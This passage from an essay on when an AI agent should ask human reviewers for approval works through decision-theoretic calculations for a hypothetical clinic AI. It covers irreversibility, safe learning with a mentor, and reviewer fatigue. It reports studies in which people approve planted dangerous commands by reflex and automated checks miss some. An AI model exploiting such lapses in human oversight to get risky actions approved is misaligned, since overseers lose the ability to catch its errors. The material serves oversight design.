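There may also be a right answer that is hard to find because the question is a moral one. MacAskill and colleagues argue that the formula for the value of information applies here too. They use "moral information" for anything, such as an argument, an experience or an intuition, that ought to change a person's beliefs about a fundamental moral question. They chose the term to avoid taking a position on what moral facts are or how people know them.

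Their main example is a foundation with $10 million to give away. It can fund malaria prevention, which buys one year of healthy human life for every $100, or 100,000 years in all. Or it can fund campaigns that get hens out of cages, at 3,800 hens for every $100. The foundation's leader is 99% sure that moving a hen out of a cage has no moral value, and gives a 1% chance that it is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. If it is worth that much, the hen campaigns would be worth 3.8 million healthy human years. A 1% chance of that is worth 38,000 years, so malaria prevention is the better choice for now.

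If the leader could learn for certain which view is correct, they would have a 1% chance of gaining 3.7 million years by switching. The information is therefore worth 37,000 years, or $3.7 million at the malaria charity's price. Real moral inquiry is less reliable. Consulting the balance of philosophical argument is worth about $2.3 million if it is right 90% of the time, and about $300,000 if it is right 75% of the time.

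At 70% reliability, one more ruling is worth nothing. Even if the arguments favoured the hens, the leader's confidence in them would rise only from 1% to 2.3%. The campaigns would then have an expected value of 87,400 human years, and the leader would still fund malaria prevention.

The clinic's AI can use the same reasoning. Suppose it is 80% confident in the moral view that favours release, and the payoffs are the same as before. Advice from someone who is right about such questions with probability s is worth 18s − 10. That is 4.4 if the advice is 80% reliable and 0.8 if it is 60% reliable. Advice that is less than about 56% reliable is worth nothing. Estimating s is difficult because nobody has an answer key for moral questions.

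The other numbers are hard to justify too. MacAskill and colleagues accept that conclusions drawn from moral uncertainty depend on controversial assumptions about how probable each moral view is and how its stakes compare with those of other views. Their example is Harry, who enjoys eating chicken. Ordinary morality, in their simplified version, gives an animal's welfare one ten-thousandth of the weight of a human's. A view that weighs them equally could either raise the weight of animals or lower the weight of humans. Eating chicken scores 99 on the ordinary view. On the equal view, it scores −9,900 if the weight of animals is raised, but only −0.99 if the weight of humans is lowered. Both comparisons are reasonable, and Harry's best choice may depend on which one he uses.

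The clinic case has the same problem. The view that a dead man's privacy outweighs his daughter's interest could mean that his privacy matters a great deal or that her interest matters very little. Suppose a wrongful release scores −50 on the first interpretation and −1 on the second. At −50, one more 80% ruling is worth 4.4. At −1, the AI should release the file immediately, and the ruling is worth nothing because one refusal would not change that decision.

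One response is to give each interpretation some probability. If the AI thinks the two are equally likely, the expected score for a wrongful release is −25.5. It should release the file after the 2–1 vote, but another ruling would be worth about 2.5 because a refusal would stop the release. MacAskill and colleagues find this approach somewhat plausible, but they warn that the interpretation with the higher stakes tends to dominate, and that letting a very improbable interpretation decide begins to look like fanaticism.

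They also reply that a rough estimate is often enough. A person can ask how likely an inquiry is to change their view for good reasons, and how much better their decision would be if it did. They can estimate the likelihood from how much time they have spent on such questions before, how often they changed their mind, and how much difference it made. The clinic's AI could similarly record how often a fourth ruling changed its action in cases like this one. It could then make an estimate without a precise probability for every moral view, though it would still have to judge how much each change mattered.

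The philosopher Christian Tarsney objected that changes of mind may be a sign of overconfidence. People can be too impressed by a new argument, so a record of changed views can exaggerate what they learned. MacAskill and colleagues agree that this probably happens often. But they point out that overconfidence can also stop people from changing their minds when they should, and that self-interest, conformity and attachment to the status quo make moral beliefs harder to shift. They don't show which error is larger, so they don't settle how large the estimate should be. If the clinic kept a record of changed actions, someone, perhaps the lawyer, would need to check later whether the changes were improvements.

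## How do stakes and reversibility change the answer?

In the clinic calculation, another ruling was worth 4.4 points because a wrong release lost 50 and waiting lost none. The 50 points reflect both how much harm a wrong release does and how much of that harm the clinic can repair. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, shows that the two can vary independently. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but hardly calls for special precautions. A large payment to the wrong supplier is serious, but the bank may be able to return all of it. The harm from delay is a third quantity, separate from both.

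### The size of the loss

Suppose the AI sends the daughter a link that it can cancel until she opens it, and that this lets the clinic repair 90% of the harm from a wrong release. The loss then falls from 50 to 5. After the 2–1 vote, releasing the file is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7. If a fourth reviewer refused, the probability that release is right would fall to 0.5, but releasing would still be worth 2.5. The AI would send the link whatever the fourth reviewer said, so her ruling is worth 0 and the AI shouldn't wait for it.

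Another ruling becomes more valuable as the loss grows, but only up to a point. The table varies only the loss, so a correct release is still worth 10 points.

| Loss from a wrong release | Probability needed to release | Best action now | Value of one more ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | Release | 0 |
| 30 | 0.75 | Release | 3.2 |
| 40 | 0.80 | Either | 4.8 |
| 50 | 0.83 | Withhold | 4.4 |
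| 100 | 0.91 | Withhold | 2.4 |
| 200 | 0.95 | Withhold | 0 |

If it didn't ask, the AI would release the file when the loss is between 10 and 40, so the ruling is valuable because a refusal would stop it. Above 40, it would withhold the file, and the ruling is valuable because an approval would let it go ahead. Once the loss reaches 160, one more approval is no longer enough, but two might be. At a loss of 200, the next two rulings together are worth about 3.5. When the stakes are very high, the AI should therefore plan to ask several people or withhold the file.

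### The cost of waiting

Now suppose the loss is 50 again, but a correct release is worth d points less if the AI waits for the fourth ruling. The value of asking becomes

0.64 × (10 − d) − 0.04 × 50 = 4.4 − 0.64d,

which reaches 0 when d is about 6.9. Beyond that, the AI should stop asking and withhold the file, because even an approved release would come too late to justify the remaining risk.

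Urgency can also favour release. If a wrong release counts as a loss of 30, releasing the file immediately is worth 2, and the value of asking is 3.2 − 0.64d. This value falls to 0 at d = 5, and above that the AI should release the file without asking again.

The harm from delay doesn't always grow steadily. A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, distinguishes delays that gradually reduce an action's benefits from delays that miss a window of opportunity. If the daughter wants a detail for her speech at her father's funeral on Saturday, waiting until Friday may do no harm, but by Sunday the detail may be useless to her. The AI should find out when she needs the file and how soon the reviewer can answer.

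### Why an irreversible choice can carry an extra cost

Irreversibility also matters when more information is on its way. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Arrow and Fisher use the example, as Sunstein describes it, of a redwood forest that the authorities can either preserve or open to clear-cut logging. If they preserve it now, they can still allow logging later, but if they log it now, they can't use anything they later learn about the forest's value. Henry's example, in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), is a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry shows that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are risk-neutral.

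Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out a simple version with two periods. If B(0, θ) is the later benefit of having preserved the land, B(1, θ) is the later benefit of having developed it, and θ is whatever remains unknown today, then the option value of waiting is

E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}.

The first term is the expected benefit of choosing after learning θ, and the second is the expected benefit of choosing from current averages. The difference is never negative, because someone who learns θ can always make the same choice they would have made without learning it.

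In the clinic example, suppose a wrong release means a loss of 30. Releasing the file now is worth 2 and withholding it for good is worth 0, so an AI that compared only those two actions would release it. But if a fourth reviewer is about to answer and the delay is harmless, withholding the file until she answers is worth 5.2. Releasing it immediately would give up the option value of waiting, which is 5.2 − 2 = 3.2.

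This is the same 3.2 that the table lists as the value of one more ruling. Fisher also interprets option value as the value of information to someone who has kept the choice open. An AI that has already calculated the value of another ruling should therefore not add a second penalty for the irreversibility of release. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) use an older name for the same idea in *Quasi-Option Value* and warn against treating it as a separate benefit. Quasi-option value is a correction to an analysis that ignored the chance to learn.

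If nobody expects to learn anything, the correction is zero. Suppose no fourth reviewer is available, or the staff disagree because of settled differences in values and the clinic has no rule that would make a larger poll decisive. The AI should then compare releasing now, worth 2, with withholding for good, worth 0. Irreversibility may still be part of why a wrong release counts as a loss of 30, but it gives no further reason to wait. Fisher and Hanemann explain that Arrow and Fisher wanted decision-makers to reduce the expected benefits of irreversible actions and then weigh those benefits against the costs as usual, not to treat such actions as always wrong.

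### Learning from a small or reversible trial

So far, the information has arrived while the AI waits, but sometimes the only way to get it is to act. Fisher and Hanemann call this "dependent learning" and give the example of drilling exploratory wells off the California coast to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. They agree that the case for some development is stronger if only development can provide the information. How much development is needed depends on how quickly the information comes, and a few wells may be enough without building the whole oilfield. They think the main uncertainty in environmental decisions is more often about what development would destroy, and that research can usually reduce that uncertainty without any development.

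A reversible trial has the same advantage at lower risk. Suppose the clinic's reviewers split over whether the AI should send appointment reminders by text instead of by letter. The AI can send texts for a month, count the missed appointments and complaints, and go back to letters if the results are poor. The AI could learn something none of the reviewers knew. But if one reviewer objects that texts intrude on patients' privacy, the number of missed appointments won't resolve that objection.

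For the father's file, the AI could first send the daughter's surgeon only the page that lists hereditary diseases. Suppose the surgeon's reply would show for certain whether releasing the rest is right, and that sending the page does k points of harm if releasing the rest is wrong. With the original loss of 50, this trial is worth 8 − 0.2k, which is better than a fourth ruling if k is less than 18. The surgeon's reply would probably be less conclusive, so the trial would be worth less. The AI also needs permission to send even one page.

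### Learners that ask a mentor for help

An AI that faces many cases over time can't keep asking humans about every one, and it can't learn by trial and error to avoid mistakes that it can't undo. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied when such an AI can be safe. By "catastrophe" they mean any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error.

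In each round, their agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what the mentor would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities, so small risks accumulate. A one-in-a-thousand risk, repeated a thousand times, leads to catastrophe about 63% of the time. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

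The agent must be able to apply an answer from one situation to similar ones. Plaut and colleagues call this "local generalization" and write it as

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

Here m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, μ is the probability that an action avoids catastrophe, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two situations, and L is a constant. In words, the agent adds little risk by copying what the mentor did in a nearby situation.

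This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks about a shrinking share of its cases, its regret can approach 1, meaning it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, where an answer in one section doesn't help the agent in the others. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most of them.

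The result improves if the mentor's policy belongs to a known set of policies that is simple enough to learn. The agent then follows its best guess in familiar situations and asks the mentor in unfamiliar ones. As the number of rounds grows, its regret and the share of rounds in which it asks both approach zero.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this result to agents that also have to do useful work, in environments where one action can permanently change what is possible later. It gives the example of an agent choosing between two untried actions, one leading to "Heaven" and the other to "Hell", with no way back from either. The agent can't tell which is which without help. With a mentor, and under assumptions similar to those above, the average gap between the agent's reward and the mentor's approaches zero, and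 so does the rate at which the agent asks questions.

These guarantees are about the long run, which can be very long. The limit on the number of questions grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions and a million rounds, the limit is about 530,000 questions, before allowing for constants that could raise or lower it. The agent must also measure perfectly how similar two situations are, and Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

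A panel that disagrees creates a more basic problem, because both papers assume one mentor with a fixed policy. If the clinic's AI asks whoever is on duty, two nearly identical requests can get opposite answers, and there may be no simple policy that matches them all. The proof in the 2025 paper assumes such a policy exists, and the usual results without that assumption are too weak to support its guarantee. The meaning of regret also becomes unclear, because regret compares the AI with a single mentor, and the clinic has three with different policies.

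Disagreement could even make the algorithm ask less. It treats a proposed action as familiar if the mentor chose that action in a similar earlier case. Suppose one reviewer approved the release of a file with psychiatric notes and another refused to release a similar file. For the next such file, the algorithm would treat release and refusal as equally familiar and, apart from occasional random questions, act without asking. Different answers to very similar cases are a sign that either action is fairly safe if they come from a single mentor, but if they come from several, they may only reflect which reviewer was on duty.

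The clinic could make the panel count as a single mentor by fixing a rule for combining the rulings, such as following the majority of the same three people. The AI could then learn to imitate the panel if the panel's combined answers meet the other assumptions. But the guarantee would only be that the AI is almost as safe as the panel, which can be consistently wrong.

### When withholding is the irreversible choice

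In Plaut and colleagues' model, the mentor answers before the agent has to act, so waiting for help does no harm. The clinic's AI may have to withhold the file for days while it waits. This is not always safe, because the daughter's surgeon might need the family history by Friday.

So far, withholding has scored 0 even when release was right. Suppose instead that wrongly withholding the file loses h points. Release is then the better choice if its probability of being right exceeds 50/(60 + h). After the 2–1 vote that probability is 0.8, so the AI should release the file instead of withholding it by default if h is greater than 2.5, which is a fairly small harm.

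If the surgeon could operate wrongly without the file, h might also be 50. The AI then needs a probability of only about 0.45 to release the file. After the 2–1 vote, a fourth ruling is worth nothing, because the AI should release the file even if that ruling is a refusal. After a 1–2 vote, a fourth ruling is worth 1.6 points if it can arrive before Friday, although it was worth nothing when withholding was harmless. If it can't arrive until Monday, the clinic could ask the surgeon to postpone the operation, as long as postponing does less than 1.6 points of harm.

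If the AI still lacks a required approval, it should spend the time before Friday looking for someone who can authorize the release.

Climate policy has the same structure on a larger scale. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes two irreversible losses: money that governments spend on cutting emissions and can't recover, and warming that continues while they wait for better science. Sunstein reports that the judge Richard Posner favoured early cuts because they buy an option to slow warming more cheaply later, while others argued that uncertainty was a reason to invest less. Sunstein concludes that such problems often involve "irreversibilities, not irreversibility", and that the right choice depends on how likely and how large the losses are on each side. An AI can't work that out just from knowing which option is called "cautious".

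### Judging reversibility in advance

Even when the AI has identified all the losses, it has to predict which ones the clinic could repair. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how far an action's effects would fade by themselves and how far people could reverse them if they tried. The daughter may become less distressed about what she reads, but the clinic can't make her forget it.

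Whether an action counts as reversible also depends on how it is described. Sunstein observes that every act is irreversible if we describe it narrowly enough, because the time it took is gone. For an AI, it is probably more dangerous to describe an action so broadly that it seems reversible. An AI that describes a release as "adding a file to a patient's account" can conclude that deleting the file restores the account exactly. But if the release told a woman her father's psychiatric history, deleting the file achieves very little. The OECD gives the similar example of a replanted forest, which may look just like the original and still have a different ecology.

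Software can use past sequences of events to predict whether an action is reversible. Plaut and colleagues describe a method by Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) in which software infers that it can't return from one state to another if the second always comes before the first. At the clinic, "unread" always comes before "read", so the method would give the right answer. But it can be wrong when the records are incomplete. If nobody has ever tried to cancel a link, cancelling may look impossible when it is easy. If the records show only where files are stored, deleting a file may look like a complete reversal. Plaut and colleagues note that the method has no formal guarantee on regret.

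Repair also requires someone to notice the mistake. Suppose the clinic can reduce the loss from a wrong release from 50 to 5 if it discovers the release in time, but it misses half of them. The expected loss is then 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 50 = 27.5, and another ruling is worth 2.8. An AI that assumed every mistake was repairable would value the ruling at 0 and release the file without asking.

Some losses can't be weighed this way. According to Sunstein, people who call the extinction of a species irreversible often mean that something unique has been lost, which no amount of another good can replace. A dead man's confidence in his doctor may be irreplaceable in the same way. If the clinic pays compensation after a wrongful release, the AI shouldn't count the payment as restoring his privacy.

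## What does asking do to the people who answer?

Whatever the stakes, another ruling is only useful if the reviewer thinks about it. The clinic calculation assumed that the reviewer was right 80% of the time, however many requests she had already seen that day. But real reviewers get tired, bored and busy. Oversight fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate, and it means that an AI's policy on when to ask partly determines how good the answers are.

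Each question therefore takes the reviewer's time and makes her later rulings less reliable. For the father's file, a fourth ruling from a reviewer who is right with probability s is worth 18s − 10, so each percentage point of reliability is worth 0.18. Suppose one more question lowers her reliability by one percentage point for the rest of the day, and she still has 20 similar cases to rule on. Those cases then lose 20 × 0.18 = 3.6 points of value. Her ruling on the file was worth 4.4, so the net gain is only 0.8, before counting her time. An AI that counted only the minute she spends on each request would ask too often.

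The one-point drop is an invented figure. Most of the evidence about the real effect comes from programmers who supervise AI agents and from doctors who receive computer alerts.

### Anthropic's study of permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a manual mode in which it asks for the user's permission before it runs a command or changes a file. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes an experiment on how carefully people answer these requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command could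 not run.

Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused a dangerous command. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which an automated check rather than the user reviews commands, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

The testers would also have been a weak backup to the automated check. The check let 116 commands through, and testers refused 6 of those, about 5%. The check also flagged most of the commands that the testers flagged.

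In Anthropic's data from ordinary use, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. Anthropic infers that many people approve individual commands by reflex.

One reason for caution about these results is that Anthropic ran the study in support of its own product and published it to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files are at risk. The drop from 17% to 5% may partly reflect differences between testers, since people who click quickly may also get through more prompts. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized the dangerous prompt's position.

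The 97% approval rate is even harder to interpret, because approving a routine request is usually correct. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a user who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time. Rejecting a plan doesn't show that the user spotted a danger either, because the user may just want a different design. A plan contains more to disagree with than a command does.

The comparison is also with people who click through prompts as usual, not with people who read each one. Anthropic reported in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that the check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, and conceded that the switch is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The developer Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but points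 out that, by the newer figure, the check still fails to block 11% of dangerous commands.

### What a routine approval is worth as evidence

If an AI treats approvals as evidence, it needs to know how much more often people approve safe requests than dangerous ones. By Bayes' rule,

odds of safety after an approval = odds before × P(approve | safe) / P(approve | dangerous).

Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. If people approve 97% of safe commands, an approval multiplies the odds that a command is safe by only about 1.12 (0.97/0.864). An approval from a reviewer who is right 80% of the time multiplies those odds by 4 (0.8/0.2). It would take about twelve independent approvals of the weaker kind to match one from that reviewer.

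The two percentages come from different populations, so 1.1 is a rough illustration. The 97% comes from real users who were working on their own projects and answering every kind of prompt, including an unknown number of dangerous ones. The 86.4% comes from paid testers who each saw one planted command.

An experiment that measured both rates in the same people found a higher ratio. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. In one group, 34 people approved or denied each of 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them. They approved 94.1% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of the others, a ratio of 2.3.

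| Whose approval | Approves a sound request | Approves one that deserves refusal | An approval multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic reviewer who is right 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Yan, approval of every action | 94.1% | 40.3% | 2.3 |
| Anthropic, early in a session | 97% | 83% | 1.17 |
| Anthropic, all sessions | 97% | 86.4% | 1.12 |
| Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | 97% | 95% | 1.02 |

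The Anthropic rows are based on the assumption that people approve safe requests at the same rate throughout a session. The Yan row averages over very different actions. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, a fairly harmless action that nobody had asked for. Only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. For the public post alone, the ratio would be about 4.6.

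For the father's file, the difference determines whether the AI should ask. After the 2–1 vote, an approval that multiplies the odds of safety by 1.12 would raise the probability that release is right from 0.80 to only 0.82, still below the break-even point, so asking would have no value. An approval that multiplies the odds by 2.3 would raise it to 0.90, and asking would be worth 3.5 points. On Anthropic's figures, people refuse 13.6% of dangerous requests and perhaps 3% of safe ones, so one refusal multiplies the odds of danger by about 4.5. The AI should therefore take a refusal seriously even from someone who approves almost everything.

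### What happens as requests repeat

Hospitals and clinics had this problem long before AI agents did. Their record systems interrupt doctors with reminders and warnings, and doctors dismiss most of them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, including about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations.

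Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per patient visit. At that rate, a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Clinicians who dismissed a reminder the first time dismissed later repeats 87.9% of the time.

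The study by Ancker and colleagues doesn't support the idea that fatigue makes any alert less effective with exposure. Of the six new reminders it followed from their introduction, only the one for flu vaccination showed an early peak and then a fall, and patients who came in late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept alerts. The problem seemed to be too many alerts at once, and alerts that contained nothing new. However, in a randomized trial by Embi and Leonard, which the same paper cites, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

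Nobody checked whether each dismissal in the New York data was a mistake, and many such dismissals are appropriate. The study was also observational, so clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways. It still independently supports the idea that people pay less attention to each request when they receive more of them. It also suggests that tired people don't necessarily say yes. Tired programmers approve commands and tired doctors dismiss reminders. Both choose the answer that lets them get back to work. If the clinic's software made refusal the quickest option, its tired reviewers might refuse too often.

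Reviews of AI-written code show a similar drift over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and they left 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period.

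Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than well-founded trust, because people who had learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code just as closely. But if the agents' code improved, reviewers would have fewer faults to point out, so they would approve more and comment less even if they were just as attentive. The researchers had no direct measure of the code's quality.

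If reviewers do become less attentive as requests accumulate, asking about everything can be less safe than asking about some things. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who catches every dangerous action at first, but whose detection rate then falls by two percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. When the decline began after 25 requests, the safest policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending every action let 57% through. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and the simulated reviewer never takes a break, so the results don't establish how often fatigue makes extra requests harmful in practice.

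### Several cases and one person

Even someone who never tires can answer only so many questions. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several tasks that compete for one person's attention. Each task has its own agent and lacks one piece of information. In each period, the agent can search the records for that information or do work that doesn't depend on it. The agent can also send a question to the person, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. If the agent finds the information before the person answers, it withdraws the question.

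An agent with no other work left should keep searching while it waits for the person if

q(η + w/a) > c.

Here q is the probability that the next search succeeds, a is the probability that the person is available in a given period, and η, w and c are the burdens of an answer, a period of delay and a search. If a search succeeds, the person doesn't have to answer, and the AI avoids an average wait of 1/a periods. Suppose the clinic's AI asks the father's doctor whether he ever consented to sharing his records. It should keep searching his scanned letters while she is with patients, and cancel the question if it finds the consent form.

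The option to withdraw can make an agent ask more, because the agent can ask early and keep searching. In one example, the option lowers the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55 but raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. So an AI that asks fewer questions isn't necessarily using people's attention better.

Wang and colleagues also prove that no method of scoring each question separately always gives the best order. Suppose task A is urgent and has a 75% chance that its answer is somewhere in the records, while task B is less urgent and has only a 10% chance. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first. But if there is also a task C, which is even less urgent and which only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first and let A's agent search. That agent will probably find the answer, leaving the person free for C. An agent that sees only its own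 task can't determine the best order, so the questions need central coordination.

In 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, a policy that accounted for competition between tasks had an average cost 18% to 31% lower than three simple rules, such as always asking and putting the most urgent task first. Most of that reduction came from weighing searches against questions sensibly. Coordination lowered the cost by only 1.1% compared with a policy that weighed them this way for each task but ignored competition between tasks. In a separate set of simulations, the advantage over that policy reached 12.1% with 48 tasks, so a clinic with a few open cases would gain much less from coordination than one with dozens.

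In the model, every answer is correct and one answer settles the question. The model therefore counts the delay each question causes other tasks but not any loss of attention, and it cannot represent a split verdict. If reviewers tire, a badly chosen question would do more harm than the model accounts for.

### Asking someone who would not intervene

A question can also be useless to an alert reviewer. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) studies an AI that either acts or asks, and a human who either trusts it or steps in. Only the AI knows how risky its proposal is, and only the human knows how much they mind the risk. In a contextual bandit, each round brings a new situation that earlier actions did not cause.

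In Tong's example, a warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator can't see from the floor. The grasp has an expected value of 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so for her the expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, and she would let the robot go ahead. If being asked wouldn't change her mind, asking only incurs the 100-point penalty for a question. The robot therefore doesn't ask, and the stack will probably fall.

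Now suppose the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks *only* when it has found a hazard. She then learns about the bracket from the question and stops the grasp. The robot is only 50% sure that she is the kind of operator who would want to stop it, but the arrangement still gains 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 points on average. Asking helps in this model only if the human would then intervene, and she intervenes because the robot asks rarely enough for a question to signal a hazard.

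An AI that asks before every action can't send that signal. This may be part of why Anthropic's testers missed so much, since the dangerous prompt came in the same form as dozens of harmless ones. But the testers could have seen the danger by reading the command, whereas the warehouse operator had no way to see the bracket. Tong also assumes that the AI recognizes the hazard. If an AI asked rarely because it overlooked hazards, its silence would falsely reassure people.

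### Fewer, larger and better questions

The clinic's AI could start by asking for one ruling on its whole plan, instead of asking separately whether it may check the daughter's identity, open the file, remove the psychiatric notes and send the rest. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans more than with single steps, although it doesn't prove that they catch more mistakes. The plan must also state where it stops. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that agents sometimes did more than people expected while staying inside the workspace they had permission to use.

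Batching questions, or saving them up to ask together, reduces interruptions. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, one participant wanted a single alert when all the blood tests were back, because doctors spend so much time thinking about that. Participants said they quickly dismissed alerts that arrived at the wrong moment, such as when they had opened a patient's chart for another purpose. The AI should batch only cases that can wait, so a request with a surgeon's Friday deadline should go out alone. Reviewers should also rule on each case separately, since a single button to approve the whole batch would encourage rubber-stamping.

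All the clinic's questions should pass through one queue, even if several AI agents generate them. The queue software can merge duplicates, withdraw questions that agents have since answered themselves, and hold back a repeat until there is new information for the reviewer. It can also divide the work among reviewers. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and having a second person recheck any long run of approvals by one reviewer.

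Asking fewer questions is not enough to make people answer them carefully. In another of Yan's groups, people set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But people chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, and they approved 66.8% of the unnecessary actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on every action. The comparison is imperfect because people's own rules determined which prompts they saw, but it gives no sign that they used the time they saved to examine the remaining questions more carefully.

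The content of the question also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with AI agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions to go ahead without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from a mistake. "Send a dead patient's psychiatric history to his daughter? We can't take it back" gives the clinic's reviewers a reason to stop and think, which "Approve action 4417?" does not.

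The clinic can use Anthropic's method to test whether any of this works. With the staff's agreement, it could insert an invented request that plainly deserves refusal and count how many reviewers catch it. These tests also take reviewers' attention, so they should be rare. If a reviewer with the authority to release files misses most of them, her approval may still count as permission, but the AI should not treat it as evidence that release is right.

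## Does asking the same people again change the split?

Suppose the clinic's AI puts the daughter's request to the same three reviewers again, with no new facts and no discussion. A second round might remove the 2–1 split if it came from a wrong click or a passing mood, but it will usually produce the same split if each reviewer has a settled view. Studies of repeated moral choices suggest that a little more than half of the disagreement on a contested case comes from settled differences between people, and the rest from people answering differently from one day to the next.

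### Repeating a moral choice

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in factors such as the years of life they would gain and their time on the waiting list. Each person made 60 choices per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, in varying order to make them harder to recognize. The analysis covers the 52 people who completed at least half the choices.

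The researchers measured response stability, which is the share of a person's repeated answers that match that person's most frequent answer. Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten is 80% stable, and the lowest possible score is 50%. Average stability was 99.0% to 99.6% on the three choices that almost everyone agreed on, and 85.8% to 87.9% on the three that divided people.

Haste doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers. On one contested choice, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature. People's answers were least consistent when their own weights gave the two patients nearly equal scores.

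Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people over three to five sessions. In the easiest repeated choices, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the hardest, four features favoured each patient. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% and was higher for the harder choices.

Both studies asked members of the public about imaginary patients, but experts also change their answers about real patients. In *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022) analysed two sets of repeated diagnoses. Radiologists who saw the same mammogram again three to nine months later typically changed their diagnosis 21% of the time. For X-rays of the lower spine, the figure was 13% after three months. Experts were more likely to change a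 diagnosis if their colleagues disagreed about the image, whether or not the majority was right.

Judgments of chatbot answers may be even less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of responses, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in only 17 of the 29 where their first preference had been slight. These figures are rough because only ten people took part.

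### How much of the disagreement lasts

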